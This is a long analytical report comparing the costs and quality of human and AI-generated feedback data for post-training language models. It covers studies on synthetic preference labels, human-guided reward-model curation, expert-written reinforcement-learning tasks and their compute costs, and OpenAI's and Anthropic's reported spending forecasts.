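The $13,000 figure is an upper limit on the cost of catching up with synthetic data using human data. For helpfulness, the study trained no models on human datasets between 769 and 10,000 examples in size, so human data may have caught up well before 10,000. The abstract puts the gap at "roughly two orders of magnitude", but $13,000 is only 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data did well.

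The assumed price per label matters less. It comes from a 2022 red-teaming project in which crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, which is a different job from comparing two answers. Banerjee and colleagues varied the price only from $1.00 to $1.60. But if 10,000 examples are necessary, human labels would have to cost 4 cents each to match a $400 synthetic budget. The lowest price Sarr gives for a simple comparison, $0.30, is more than seven times that.

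On summaries, the human data was apparently worse per example as well as more expensive. Most of the gain from synthetic data came with the first $100, which bought about 5,200 pairs, while 10,000 human pairs still fell short of the synthetic peak.

The reason may be the quality of the summaries more than who judged them. In the TL;DR set, people chose between summaries that models had written around 2020, whereas Tulu 3 is a much newer model. Since the first stage of training imitates the preferred summaries, the runs using human labels were trained on older and probably weaker writing. The study therefore compares two datasets. Comparing the judges would have required people and the model to judge the same pairs of answers.

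The paper's own results show how much a dataset's source matters. One of the human datasets infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models less helpful. Nobody had asked those Reddit users which answer was more helpful, so a developer that buys this kind of "human data" saves money by doing without evaluators' judgement.

A model also judged quality, and it could favour data made by models. The researchers reduced this risk by using different models to write, label and evaluate. They also compared the evaluating model with two of the paper's authors on 50 items per task. The model agreed with each of them 66% to 78% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. With only 50 items, the figures for agreement between the two people could be off by 11 to 14 points in either direction.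 The instructions for judging summaries made length and format decisive, ahead of coverage and accuracy. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average and those trained on synthetic ones wrote 92, so some of the difference in judged quality may come from writing shorter summaries.

Two omissions make synthetic data look cheaper than it is. The models that wrote and labelled it had already gone through post-training, and the price of a cent covers only their use. If people supplied labels or demonstrations for that post-training, the developer is reusing human judgement that somebody else paid for. The budget also leaves out the cost of training on the data, although $1,000 buys 127 times as many synthetic helpfulness examples as human ones. The experiments took about 9,650 GPU-hours in total, which at just $0.33 an hour would have cost as much as both synthetic datasets.

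The results apply to small models learning ordinary tasks, with a small model writing the answers. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a stronger generator might reach a higher ceiling. AI feedback would save far more money on expert work. Sarr prices an expert's comparison at $5 to $50, so 10,000 of them would cost $50,000 to $500,000. But these are also the tasks on which a cheap model is most likely to be wrong.

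### A small verified set that guides the rest

Human labels can also be used to show a model how to label, which is a less crude way of combining human and synthetic data than simply mixing the two. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI used this method to build eight reward models, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Almost all the pairs contained model-written text, and many of the existing labels were unreliable.

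The first stage ran in eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. People verified one part of the data, which the researchers call gold, and language models labelled the rest, called silver. Each round had three steps:

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, software looked for similar pairs that nobody had checked. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the software fetched 8 pairs when p was 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, when p was higher. A mistake therefore brought in eight new pairs and a confident correct answer only one.
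3. Several language models labelled the new pairs. Their instructions included up to eight similar gold pairs with the human verdicts, and the models voted.

The second stage needed no new human work. The team trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone and used it, together with the best model from the first stage, to decide which remaining public labels to trust. Language models settled many of the disputed ones. This left 26 million pairs for training.

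The best reward model trained on the retained pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The previous best open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. The new model's score rose to 88.6% when the team also used the 14 million rejected pairs with their labels reversed. Many of the benchmarks have machine-made labels, so the researchers also tested agreement with people on an internal set. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the human choice 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

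The reward model scored higher when humans guided the filtering. After eight rounds on an earlier version of the data, the filtered pairs produced a reward model that scored 79.0%, compared with 74.2% without human guidance. Adding reversed labels raised the scores to 83.0% and 74.5%, respectively. Liu and colleagues say that fully automatic labelling never gave them satisfactory results.

But much of the benefit that the paper credits to human labels came from people working with good tools. In a one-round test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when a model also supplied notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when the annotators could use search engines and leading language models. The annotators still had to make the final decision.

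One result in the appendix is hard to reconcile with the failure of automatic labelling. The combined votes of all the language models used as labellers scored 86.0% on the benchmarks, slightly more than the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs. The models without human guidance may have done badly partly because the early labellers were weaker. Better labellers could reduce the need for gold pairs, but the team could not afford to run the newest ones on millions of items.

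### How many pairs did people verify?

The paper's figures for human work are hard to reconcile. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or 78,000 to 117,000 in all. Liu and colleagues also write that "fewer than 500K pairs" went through full human verification. A total of about 100,000 is consistent with that, but "fewer than 500K" would be an odd way to describe it. At the stated pace, 500,000 pairs would take between three and five years.

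A total near 100,000 is more likely, since it fits the paper's advice that a number of that order is enough to train a good reward model. People would then have verified about 0.4% of the final training set, rather than the "couple percent" the paper gives.

At the stated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the verified set would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000. If the true number of pairs was 500,000, the range is $50,000 to $350,000. Either estimate probably leaves out some costs. Several authors worked on the annotations without pay. No pair took longer than five minutes, so 3,000 pairs a week would take at most 250 hours, or about six full-time jobs. If training, discussion and checking brought the annotators' weekly hours above that, the full cost of a judgement was higher.

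### Sending people only the hard items

Skywork's software picked the pairs that the models would label next. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to decide which pairs a person should see. GPT-4o first labelled every pair. The researchers then trained a reward model on those labels and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair.

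If the reward model strongly prefers GPT-4o's choice, the pair is probably easy and the label stays. If it strongly prefers the other answer, GPT-4o was probably wrong, so the method reverses the label without asking a person. People label the doubtful pairs next to these reversed ones. In the next round of training, each human label counts four times by default, and the method drops many of the remaining doubtful pairs.

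Xu and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations and on the TL;DR summaries. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the conversations with human labels for 6% of the data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries with 7%. Assigning the same number of human labels at random improved accuracy much less. Without any human labels, five rounds of retraining left accuracy almost unchanged at about 75%, which agrees with Skywork's experience.

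At $1.30 a label, labelling 6% of the 161,000 Anthropic pairs would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for all of them. If these hard pairs each take three times as long to label as an average pair, the cost rises to 18% of that for the whole set.

However, the study took its "human" labels from existing datasets rather than collecting new ones, and the researchers altered them first. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the 25% of Anthropic labels and 20% of TL;DR labels that it disagreed with. They treated the resulting labels as the correct answers. The reversals were meant to remove human errors, and models trained on the reversed labels did perform better. But labels that one reward model has made consistent are easier for another reward model to predict. Producing them also required a full set of human labels, which is the expense that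 the method is meant to avoid.

Carefully choosing which items people label doesn't always help. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained small classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tried four ways of choosing which comments to label, and none reliably beat choosing at random. The comments had already been filtered for relevance, which may have left less to gain from careful selection. This task is simpler than post-training a language model, but the result is a reason not to assume that RLTHF's savings will appear everywhere.

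### From wages to computing

AI feedback shifts spending from human labels to computing. In the Georgia Tech study, the model that wrote the helpfulness data cost $15.56 to run, and the model that judged it cost $1,052.67. Judging made up more than 98% of the total, mostly because each pair received 32 votes (k = 32 in the formula for loaded cost) and the developer paid for the computing behind every vote.

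Using a single vote would have cut the cost of labelling a pair from about 1 cent to 0.05 cents. Judging by how often the votes agreed, it would have matched the majority about 92% of the time. The other 31 votes therefore changed about 8% of the labels, at 12 cents per changed label. That is still cheap compared with paying a person, but the study did not test whether the changed labels were better.

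Extra votes, like repeat ratings by people, do not remove errors that the voters share. Banerjee and colleagues never directly compared people with the model that labelled their training data, so a steady majority shows only that the model was consistent.

The cost also rises with the length of the material. Each vote on a pair of summaries used about 680 output tokens, compared with about 390 for helpfulness, which is one reason a synthetic summary example cost nearly twice as much as a helpfulness example.

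Reinforcement learning multiplies these costs because a person or model has to score each rollout. Suppose a model makes 128 attempts at a prompt and a judge compares each attempt with a reference answer, using 32 votes. At the Georgia Tech price, scoring all 128 attempts costs $1.27, almost the same as one human label in that study. Human judgements of the same attempts would cost far more, but a developer that switches to AI feedback is likely to buy many more judgements than before. It can limit the cost by using fewer votes or by training a small reward model, which is cheaper to run, on the judge's labels.

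In a worked example of how to plan a budget, Skywork's paper (Liu and colleagues) assumes $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for a model's label guided by human examples and $0.01 for automatic filtering. The table applies these illustrative prices to the whole project, with 100,000 verified pairs, to give a rough breakdown of its cost. The company has not published its actual spending.

| Work | Pairs | Price per pair | Cost |
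|---|---|---|---|
| Human verification | 100,000 | $0.50 | $50,000 |
| Guided labelling by models | 900,000 | $0.05 | $45,000 |
| Automatic filtering | 39 million | $0.01 | $390,000 |

On these assumptions, the total cost is $485,000, of which computing accounts for 90%. Human verification of all 40 million pairs would have cost $20 million, so the developer saves about 98%.

The machine's share of the cost is easy to underestimate. In the worked example, Liu and colleagues divide $50,000 between 50,000 human-verified pairs, 500,000 guided labels and several million filtered pairs. The first two items use up the whole sum, so the filtering would put the project tens of thousands of dollars over budget.

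### What people still have to check

A developer has to check whether the model's judgements are any good, and asking the same model again can't show this. If a judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, measuring that rate to within 3 points takes roughly 680 human labels. At $1.30 each, they would cost about $890, not much less than the Georgia Tech team's whole synthetic dataset for helpfulness. At Sarr's prices for experts, the check would cost between $3,400 and $34,000 for each field with one expert per item, and more if experts disagree as much as the three psychiatrists did, because each item would then need more than one.

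In the TikTok study, human labels cost 8.3 cents each and GPT-5.2 labels cost about a tenth of a cent. In three of four comparisons, a classifier trained on nearly 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28 in total, beat one trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. Hakimi and colleagues still relied on 1,200 comments, each rated by several people, to establish this result, and they conclude that people remain essential as evaluators.

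Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A developer that sends only low-confidence items to people will miss these errors, so some of the human budget should go to items chosen at random, regardless of confidence.

The developer also needs new human labels during training to check whether the judge is still accurate, because the model's answers change. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of methods that reduce human involvement, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become easier to exploit when they rest on less independent evidence.

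All of this assumes that a person can tell which answer is better. Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation becomes more expensive as answers and chains of actions get longer, and that people may need a model's help once a task approaches the limits of expert ability. Skywork's annotators had reached that point on some items. Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. For questions that only a specialist could answer, they considered models with search tools the only practical option because they were not going to pay for experts.

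Help from a model makes the human check less independent. The original annotators of the gold set used language models to reach their verdicts. When the Skywork team labelled part of the set again, people without such tools matched the original verdicts on 81% of objective questions, while language models guided by human examples matched 93%. The models' higher score may not mean they were more accurate, because an error the original annotators copied from a model would count as correct in this comparison.

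Running a program gives evidence about code that does not depend on a person's or a model's judgement, and a search can settle many questions of fact. Answers with no such test, such as a long legal argument or a treatment plan, are harder to judge. Skywork's method mostly avoids these cases, because its annotators worked first on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The finished reward model still scores any answer, including the kinds its annotators could not judge.

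## Expert-written tasks and the compute spent on them

An expert who writes a task and its rubric instead of judging answers does the work once, however many times a model attempts the task. Mechanize, a start-up that sells training tasks to the leading AI developers, argued in August 2025 that these attempts use so much compute that developers should be willing to pay thousands of dollars for a good task.

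### One task, many rollouts

At the GPU prices used above for Llama 2, fitting a reward model costs at most about a third of a cent per preference pair. The reinforcement learning that follows costs much more, but its cost depends on how many prompts the developer runs, and those prompts need no labels. A developer can therefore buy twice as many pairs without paying for more reinforcement learning.

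Each new task, by contrast, adds to the computing bill, because the model makes a group of attempts every time the developer trains on it. The usual algorithms learn by comparing these attempts with one another, so a group teaches nothing if every attempt gets the same score. Suppose the grader only passes or fails an attempt, and the model passes with probability p. The chance that a group of G attempts contains both passes and failures is

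1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For a task that the model solves 2% of the time, this chance is 28% with 16 attempts and 73% with 64. Harder tasks therefore need larger groups, as Kourabi and Patel also note, so training on them takes more compute.

The grader has to score all of these attempts correctly. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a mid-2026 talk, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody says that a rubric should rank 100 attempts in the same order that people would. To test this, Mercor runs the model ten times on a task, and software and human reviewers check the scores. Sometimes it also tests a grader against preference labels, the older kind of judgement.

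### Mechanize's calculation

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the computing for one task by multiplying four numbers:

compute per task = tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts per run × number of runs

They price output tokens at $15 per million, xAI's API price for its model Grok 4 at the time. They use 64 rollouts per run, a number they attribute to the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They also assume that a developer uses each task five times, some in research runs and some in runs that train released models.

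Rollout length is harder to settle because it was growing fast. Erdil and colleagues put the average at about 20,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs that was already a year old. In their experience, the newest training tasks took about 100,000 tokens. Citing an Epoch AI finding that lengths were growing fivefold a year, they expected 500,000 by summer 2026. The table applies their method to each length and adds the length at which five runs cost $1,000.

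| Tokens per rollout | One rollout | One run of 64 rollouts | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.30 | $19 | $96 |
| 100,000 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| about 208,000 | $3.12 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 500,000 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |

Erdil and colleagues concluded from the 100,000-token figure that it was already inefficient to spend much less than $500 on a task. They predicted from the 500,000-token figure that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. For a task that costs $1,000, the computing costs more than the expert work only if rollouts are longer than about 208,000 tokens.

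### Why cheap tasks can waste compute

Erdil and colleagues describe data and compute as complements, meaning each is worth more when the developer has enough of the other. A badly made task uses as many rollouts as a good one, but the model learns less from it.

Suppose a developer has $1 million to spend on tasks and compute, and compute costs $2,400 per task. It can train on 400 tasks at $100 each or 294 tasks at $1,000 each. Choosing the $1,000 tasks means getting only 26% fewer, so they are the better purchase if each is at least 36% more useful than a $100 task. This threshold is low because compute is expensive. If rollouts were 20,000 tokens long and compute cost $96 per task, a $1,000 task would have to be 5.6 times as useful as a $100 one.

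The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let d be the price of a task and c the cost of the computing spent on it. Suppose that a task's usefulness grows in proportion to d^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1, and that the usefulness of separate tasks simply adds up. The developer then gets the most from its budget when

d / (d + c) = ε

If ε is 0.5, doubling the spending on a task makes it 41% more useful, and the developer should spend as much on the task as on the computing it uses. Paying $100 for a task that uses $2,400 of computing makes sense only if ε is 0.04, which means doubling the price would improve the task by about 3%. If many similar tasks are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, the developer should spend even more on each one.

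If ε is fixed, the best price for a task rises in proportion to the compute spent on it, as Erdil and colleagues predict. But that price also depends on ε, which they do not measure. Their argument therefore gives a strong reason to avoid very cheap tasks, but much weaker support for any particular price.

Whether the two inputs are complements also affects how spending changes as chips improve. Economists measure how readily buyers replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model, where σ is constant,

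spending on experts ÷ spending on compute = A × (price of expert work ÷ price of compute)^(1 − σ)

where A is a constant. Suppose expert pay stays the same while chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, as Epoch AI found. If σ is 0.5, spending on experts rises by about 22% a year relative to spending on compute. If σ is 1, the ratio does not change, and if σ is 2, it falls by a third each year. The word "complements" usually implies that σ is below 1, in which case cheaper computing gradually makes experts the larger part of the bill. Erdil and colleagues instead predict that the two kinds of spending will grow in proportion, which is what happens when budgets grow and relative prices stay the same.

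### What the computing costs a developer

Although a developer does not pay its own retail price for computing, Erdil and colleagues use that price because the developer could have sold the same capacity to customers. The retail price is a fair measure when customers are waiting for capacity, but not when the chips would otherwise be idle.

In the comments under *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), the essay's author says that retail prices can easily be three times the underlying cost. At a third of Grok 4's price, the $2,400 falls to $800. His own estimate of the compute cost of a hard software task is $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each.

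The commenter jsd points out that the two estimates use similar numbers of rollouts, since five runs of 64 make 320. The disagreement is about the cost of one rollout, which Erdil and colleagues put at $7.50. According to jsd, 500,000 tokens is not especially long for hard software tasks, which often take millions. ryan_greenblatt replies that developers also train on many smaller tasks, so the average is lower. He thinks the forecast is at least ten times too high for a typical task but more plausible for a few very good ones.

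Token prices have also fallen since August 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that a price index fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. The table repeats the calculation at these prices, with the same 64 rollouts and five runs.

| Price used | Per million tokens | Compute per task at 500,000 tokens | Rollout length at which compute costs $1,000 |
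|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's price, August 2025 | $15 | $2,400 | 208,000 tokens |
| A third of that price | $5 | $800 | 625,000 tokens |
| Index, June 2026 | $2 | $320 | 1.6 million tokens |
| Index, September 2026 | $0.99 | $158 | 3.2 million tokens |

The leading models that developers most want to improve probably cost more than the index, which is not the price of any one model. Longer rollouts also cancel much of the saving. At 99 cents per million tokens, a task with rollouts of three million tokens would use $950 of computing over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But a developer training its best model is trying to exceed that level, often with longer attempts.

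According to Foody, Mercor trained Z.ai's model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of compute, or about $278 per task. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The cost per task is between the $32 that one run would cost at the September index price and the $480 in Mechanize's calculation.

Foody does not say what those 1,800 tasks cost to make. At $2,000 each, a price he mentions elsewhere in the talk, they would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. Five such runs would bring the computing to $2.5 million, fairly close to the cost of the tasks. The $500,000 is a round number from a company that sells the tasks, and it may leave out trial runs. A leading developer training a larger model would also pay more for each rollout.

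### What developers pay for a task

Barber and Denain interviewed people in early 2026, and most of those who gave a price said $200 to $2,000 per task. Very complex software engineering tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. The usual prices were still below Mechanize's forecast of "a few thousand dollars", but that forecast had about seven months left to run.

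In his talk, Foody gives prices from around the time the forecast came due. In his example of a typical order, a customer who likes a set of legal tasks pays $2,000 for each additional one. Prices range from $50 to $10,000. He also describes a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin.

The forecast looks roughly right for complex professional tasks, though $2,000 is at the low end of "a few thousand". Neither source gives an average price, and some tasks still cost only $50.

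The volumes Foody mentions suggest that many tasks cost less than $2,000. He says some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such customer would pay $1.2 billion a year, more than half of Mercor's annualised gross revenue at the time. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, enough for about 83,000 ten-hour tasks a month, so 50,000 tasks of that length would take up 60% of their time. Mercor could have very few customers of this size, or large orders could consist mostly of quicker and cheaper tasks.

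Salaries give another rough check. A Mechanize job advertisement, *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, offers an entry-level employee $300,000 a year to think of software tasks, build them and write their graders. At $2,000 per task, this employee would have to finish 150 a year, or about three a week, to cover the salary alone. If each task took a week, it would cost about $6,000 in salary.

Erdil and colleagues also predicted that developers would move away from automatically generated tasks. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel still expected laboratories to build coding tasks automatically. One method they describe, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working code. A model can insert subtle errors or undo a programmer's earlier change, and software can delete loops or swap the branches of a condition. The method can also combine several bugs into a harder task. It keeps only bugs that make at least one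 existing test fail, so nobody has to write a grader.

This is harder outside coding. Foody argues that a model cannot reliably write the criteria for its own mistakes, and that if half the criteria are wrong, they are too noisy to train on. He makes exceptions for some coding tasks and for training a weaker model on tasks written by a stronger one. His company, Mercor, profits from selling experts' time, but his exception for code agrees with what Kourabi and Patel describe.

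A shortage of good tasks could also limit spending on them. ryan_greenblatt expects developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, because companies already know how to buy more chips but cannot expand the supply of good tasks as quickly. Part of the difficulty is managing the people who write them. If he is right, low spending on tasks does not mean that better ones would be a bad investment.

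He also calculates what $1 billion would buy, which is about what Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year. It would pay for 10 million tasks at $100 each or 1 million at $1,000 each. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 in compute per task, the compute would cost $24 billion for the $100 tasks and $2.4 billion for the $1,000 tasks. Since $24 billion is well over twice the roughly $9 billion projected for OpenAI's research compute in 2025, even a very rich developer could not make full use of 10 million tasks.

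### Simulated websites and exclusive rights

The simulated website or program in which the model works can be a large extra expense. Kourabi and Patel report that a website copy often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which implies a total of $2 million to $20 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack.

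A copy like this can support hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 website copy adds $100 per task, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500, which could exceed the price of the expert's work. Coding environments more often hold a single task, but preparing the code is comparatively cheap. Quality varies widely, and one laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies were too buggy to be useful.

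Vendors have started to sell the expert work and the software together. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in July Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces. Mercor's experts write the tasks and graders, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the model attempts the tasks.

Exclusive rights affect the price much more. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A $1,000 task would then cost $4,000 to $5,000, while the computing spent on it would still be $2,400, so the expert work would become the larger expense.

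The premium is about what a vendor would need to make up for losing three or four other sales to an exclusive deal. Losing that many is plausible in a market with only a handful of large buyers. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million, Counts Four Top U.S. AI Labs* (Shao, 2026) profiles Halluminate, which sells training environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says four of the five top American laboratories with closed models are paying customers.

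Mercor also sells the same ready-made datasets to several customers, and Foody says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars building them. He says newer laboratories tend to prefer them because it makes little sense for ten companies to build the same dataset. Sharing spreads the cost of the experts over several buyers, but each buyer still pays for its own rollouts. Human work is therefore a smaller share of total cost for developers that share tasks than for those that insist on exclusive ones.

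### When models learn the tasks

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The model could still learn from the task at that rate, because a group of 64 attempts would almost always include both successes and failures. The chance of such a mix falls to about half only when the pass rate reaches 99%. The likely reason for dropping the task earlier is that harder tasks make better use of the same compute. Interviewees also wanted tasks of varied difficulty, including some that the model could not yet solve but might solve later in training.

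Paying for an expensive task makes less sense if the model learns it quickly. In Mechanize's calculation, the compute spent on a task falls from $2,400 to $960 if the model learns it after two runs, and $960 is less than the price of a $1,000 task. Paying more can still be worthwhile if the extra money makes the task harder and so useful for longer.

Wu told Shao that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double every six to eight months, or grow by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year, to keep improving the leading models. Wing, a venture capital firm, similarly writes in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) that models quickly exhaust one-off environments and that the successful companies will be those that can keep producing new ones. Vendors benefit if customers believe these claims, and neither source gives data on how long a task remains useful.

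More complex tasks do not always require more expert work. Wu's definition of complexity includes longer rollouts and extra files, and models can produce many of the files. For Mercor's legal tasks, lawyers outline a scenario from a real project they worked on, and models help fill in the emails and documents. If expert costs rose in proportion to complexity, replacing a $1,000 task a year later would cost $2,800 to $4,000. Compute costs would still grow faster if rollouts became five times as long each year and token prices stayed the same, but a fall in token prices could reverse this.

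Simulated websites stay useful longer than the tasks set in them. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse website copies for later models, and experts can write harder tasks for the same site. Developers usually have to buy new expert-written tasks, but they keep the old rollouts and use them as training text at other stages.

Foody expects demand for tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. If an expert had to do the task once to show that it was possible, that work would cost $15,000 or $150,000 at $150 an hour, not counting the grader. At Mechanize's price and with five runs, compute would cost as much as the expert's work if rollouts averaged about 3.1 million tokens for the 100-hour task, or about 31 million for the 1,000-hour one.

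## OpenAI's spending plans and the growth of post-training cost

OpenAI has given its investors forecasts of its total spending on people and computing over several years. These forecasts show how a developer's spending might grow, while task prices show only what it might pay for one piece of expert work. Journalists have reported several versions since October 2024. OpenAI expected its data costs to fall in the first version but to rise in the second.

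### What OpenAI expected data to cost

Weinberg (2024) reported the earliest of these plans in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, published by The Information on 9 October 2024. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade.

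PC Gamer treats the plan as new and gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as about $4 billion, but that figure is almost certainly for 2024. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* cites audited accounts showing that OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, which comments on Weinberg's report, gives ChatGPT's revenue for the year as $3 billion, which also matches 2024.

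If data spending fell from $500 million in 2024 to $200 million in 2029 or 2030, it would decline by 14% to 17% a year. At a steady rate of decline, it would total a little over $2 billion by 2030, about 1% of the $200 billion that OpenAI then planned to spend by the end of the decade.

In September 2025, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI now expected to spend about $1 billion on data that year and $8 billion in 2030, which implies growth of 52% a year. The 2030 figure is 40 times the earlier one for the end of the decade.

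Some of the 40-fold difference between the two plans may arise because the figures cover different kinds of spending. The earlier figure is for acquiring training data, which could include licences for text archives. The later one covers payments to human experts and the cost of training environments.

But OpenAI's methods had also changed. It had released o1, its first reasoning model, only weeks before Weinberg's report. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. Improving models this way requires a steady supply of new tasks. PC Gamer had guessed that the falling data budget meant more training on AI-generated data, and OpenAI may well have assumed that when it made its plan in 2024.

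### Training compute grew faster

Sri Muppidi reported OpenAI's next compute forecast in The Information in the third quarter of 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, about $2 billion more than budgeted, and $19 billion in 2026. Barber and Denain describe the $19 billion as R&D compute, so it probably covers all research compute, not just final runs.

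The same forecast includes a larger figure of nearly $115 billion from 2025 to 2029. In *The $115 Billion Reason OpenAI Will Raise More Money*, Muppidi writes that OpenAI expected to "spend" this much, but The Decoder's yearly figures show that it is cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, not total costs.

OpenAI raised its forecast again in the first quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* puts training costs at $32 billion for 2026 and around $65 billion for 2027, based on another report in The Information. The forecast for 2026 had risen by 68% in about half a year.

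| Date | Spending counted | Forecast | Yearly change (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | acquiring training data | $500 million in 2024, $200 million a year by the end of the decade | −14% to −17% |
| September 2025 | experts and training environments | about $1 billion in 2025, $8 billion in 2030 | +52% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | training compute | over $9 billion in 2025, $19 billion in 2026 | +111% |
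| First quarter of 2026 | training compute | $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027, nearly $440 billion in all through 2030 | +103% |

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 allow a rough check of its forecast for training costs. Zitron reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. Unnamed people familiar with the matter confirmed the figures to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). The research and development total includes salaries, but $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was most likely for training models. If so, OpenAI spent about 18% more on training than the $9 billion it had forecast, not counting any computing from other suppliers.

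A data bill of $1 billion would be about 9% of the payments to Microsoft and 3% of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs. It would be about 4.5% of the roughly $22 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

### Data as a share of compute

OpenAI forecast that it would spend $500 million on data in 2024, about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates it spent on research compute that year. For 2025, the forecasts were $1 billion for data and $9 billion for compute, a ratio of about one to nine. Spending on data and compute therefore seems to have grown at a similar pace, if the two data budgets cover roughly the same things.

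After 2025, forecast spending on compute grows faster than spending on data. If data spending grows at a steady 52% a year, it would reach about $1.5 billion in 2026, which is 8% of the $19 billion first forecast for training and 5% of the later forecast of $32 billion. From 2026 to 2030, data would cost a total of about $21 billion, or 5% of the $440 billion forecast for training. To keep the 2025 ratio, OpenAI would have to spend about $49 billion on data over the same period.

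This comparison combines a data forecast from 2025 with a compute forecast from 2026, and OpenAI may also have raised its data budget. The nearly fivefold growth of Mercor, Handshake and micro1 is hard to explain if a large customer's data spending rises by only half, even allowing for the business that Scale lost.

The training figures also include pre-training. In 2025, OpenAI would have spent more on human data than on post-training compute only if post-training accounted for less than $1 billion of the $9 billion. This seems unlikely because OpenAI kept reusing one base model and improving it through reinforcement learning, but it has not published the split between pre-training and post-training. Some of the money may have gone to new base models that it released later or not at all.

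### Anthropic's environments and its computing bill

Anthropic's data spending is less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have budgeted that amount, which also excludes preference labels and other human work outside the environments.

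Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before going public, is a better source for its computing. Citing the filing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

Anthropic does not disclose how it divides this between customers and research. Tom's Hardware subtracts the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free use of Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, nearly five times the estimate for the first half of 2025.

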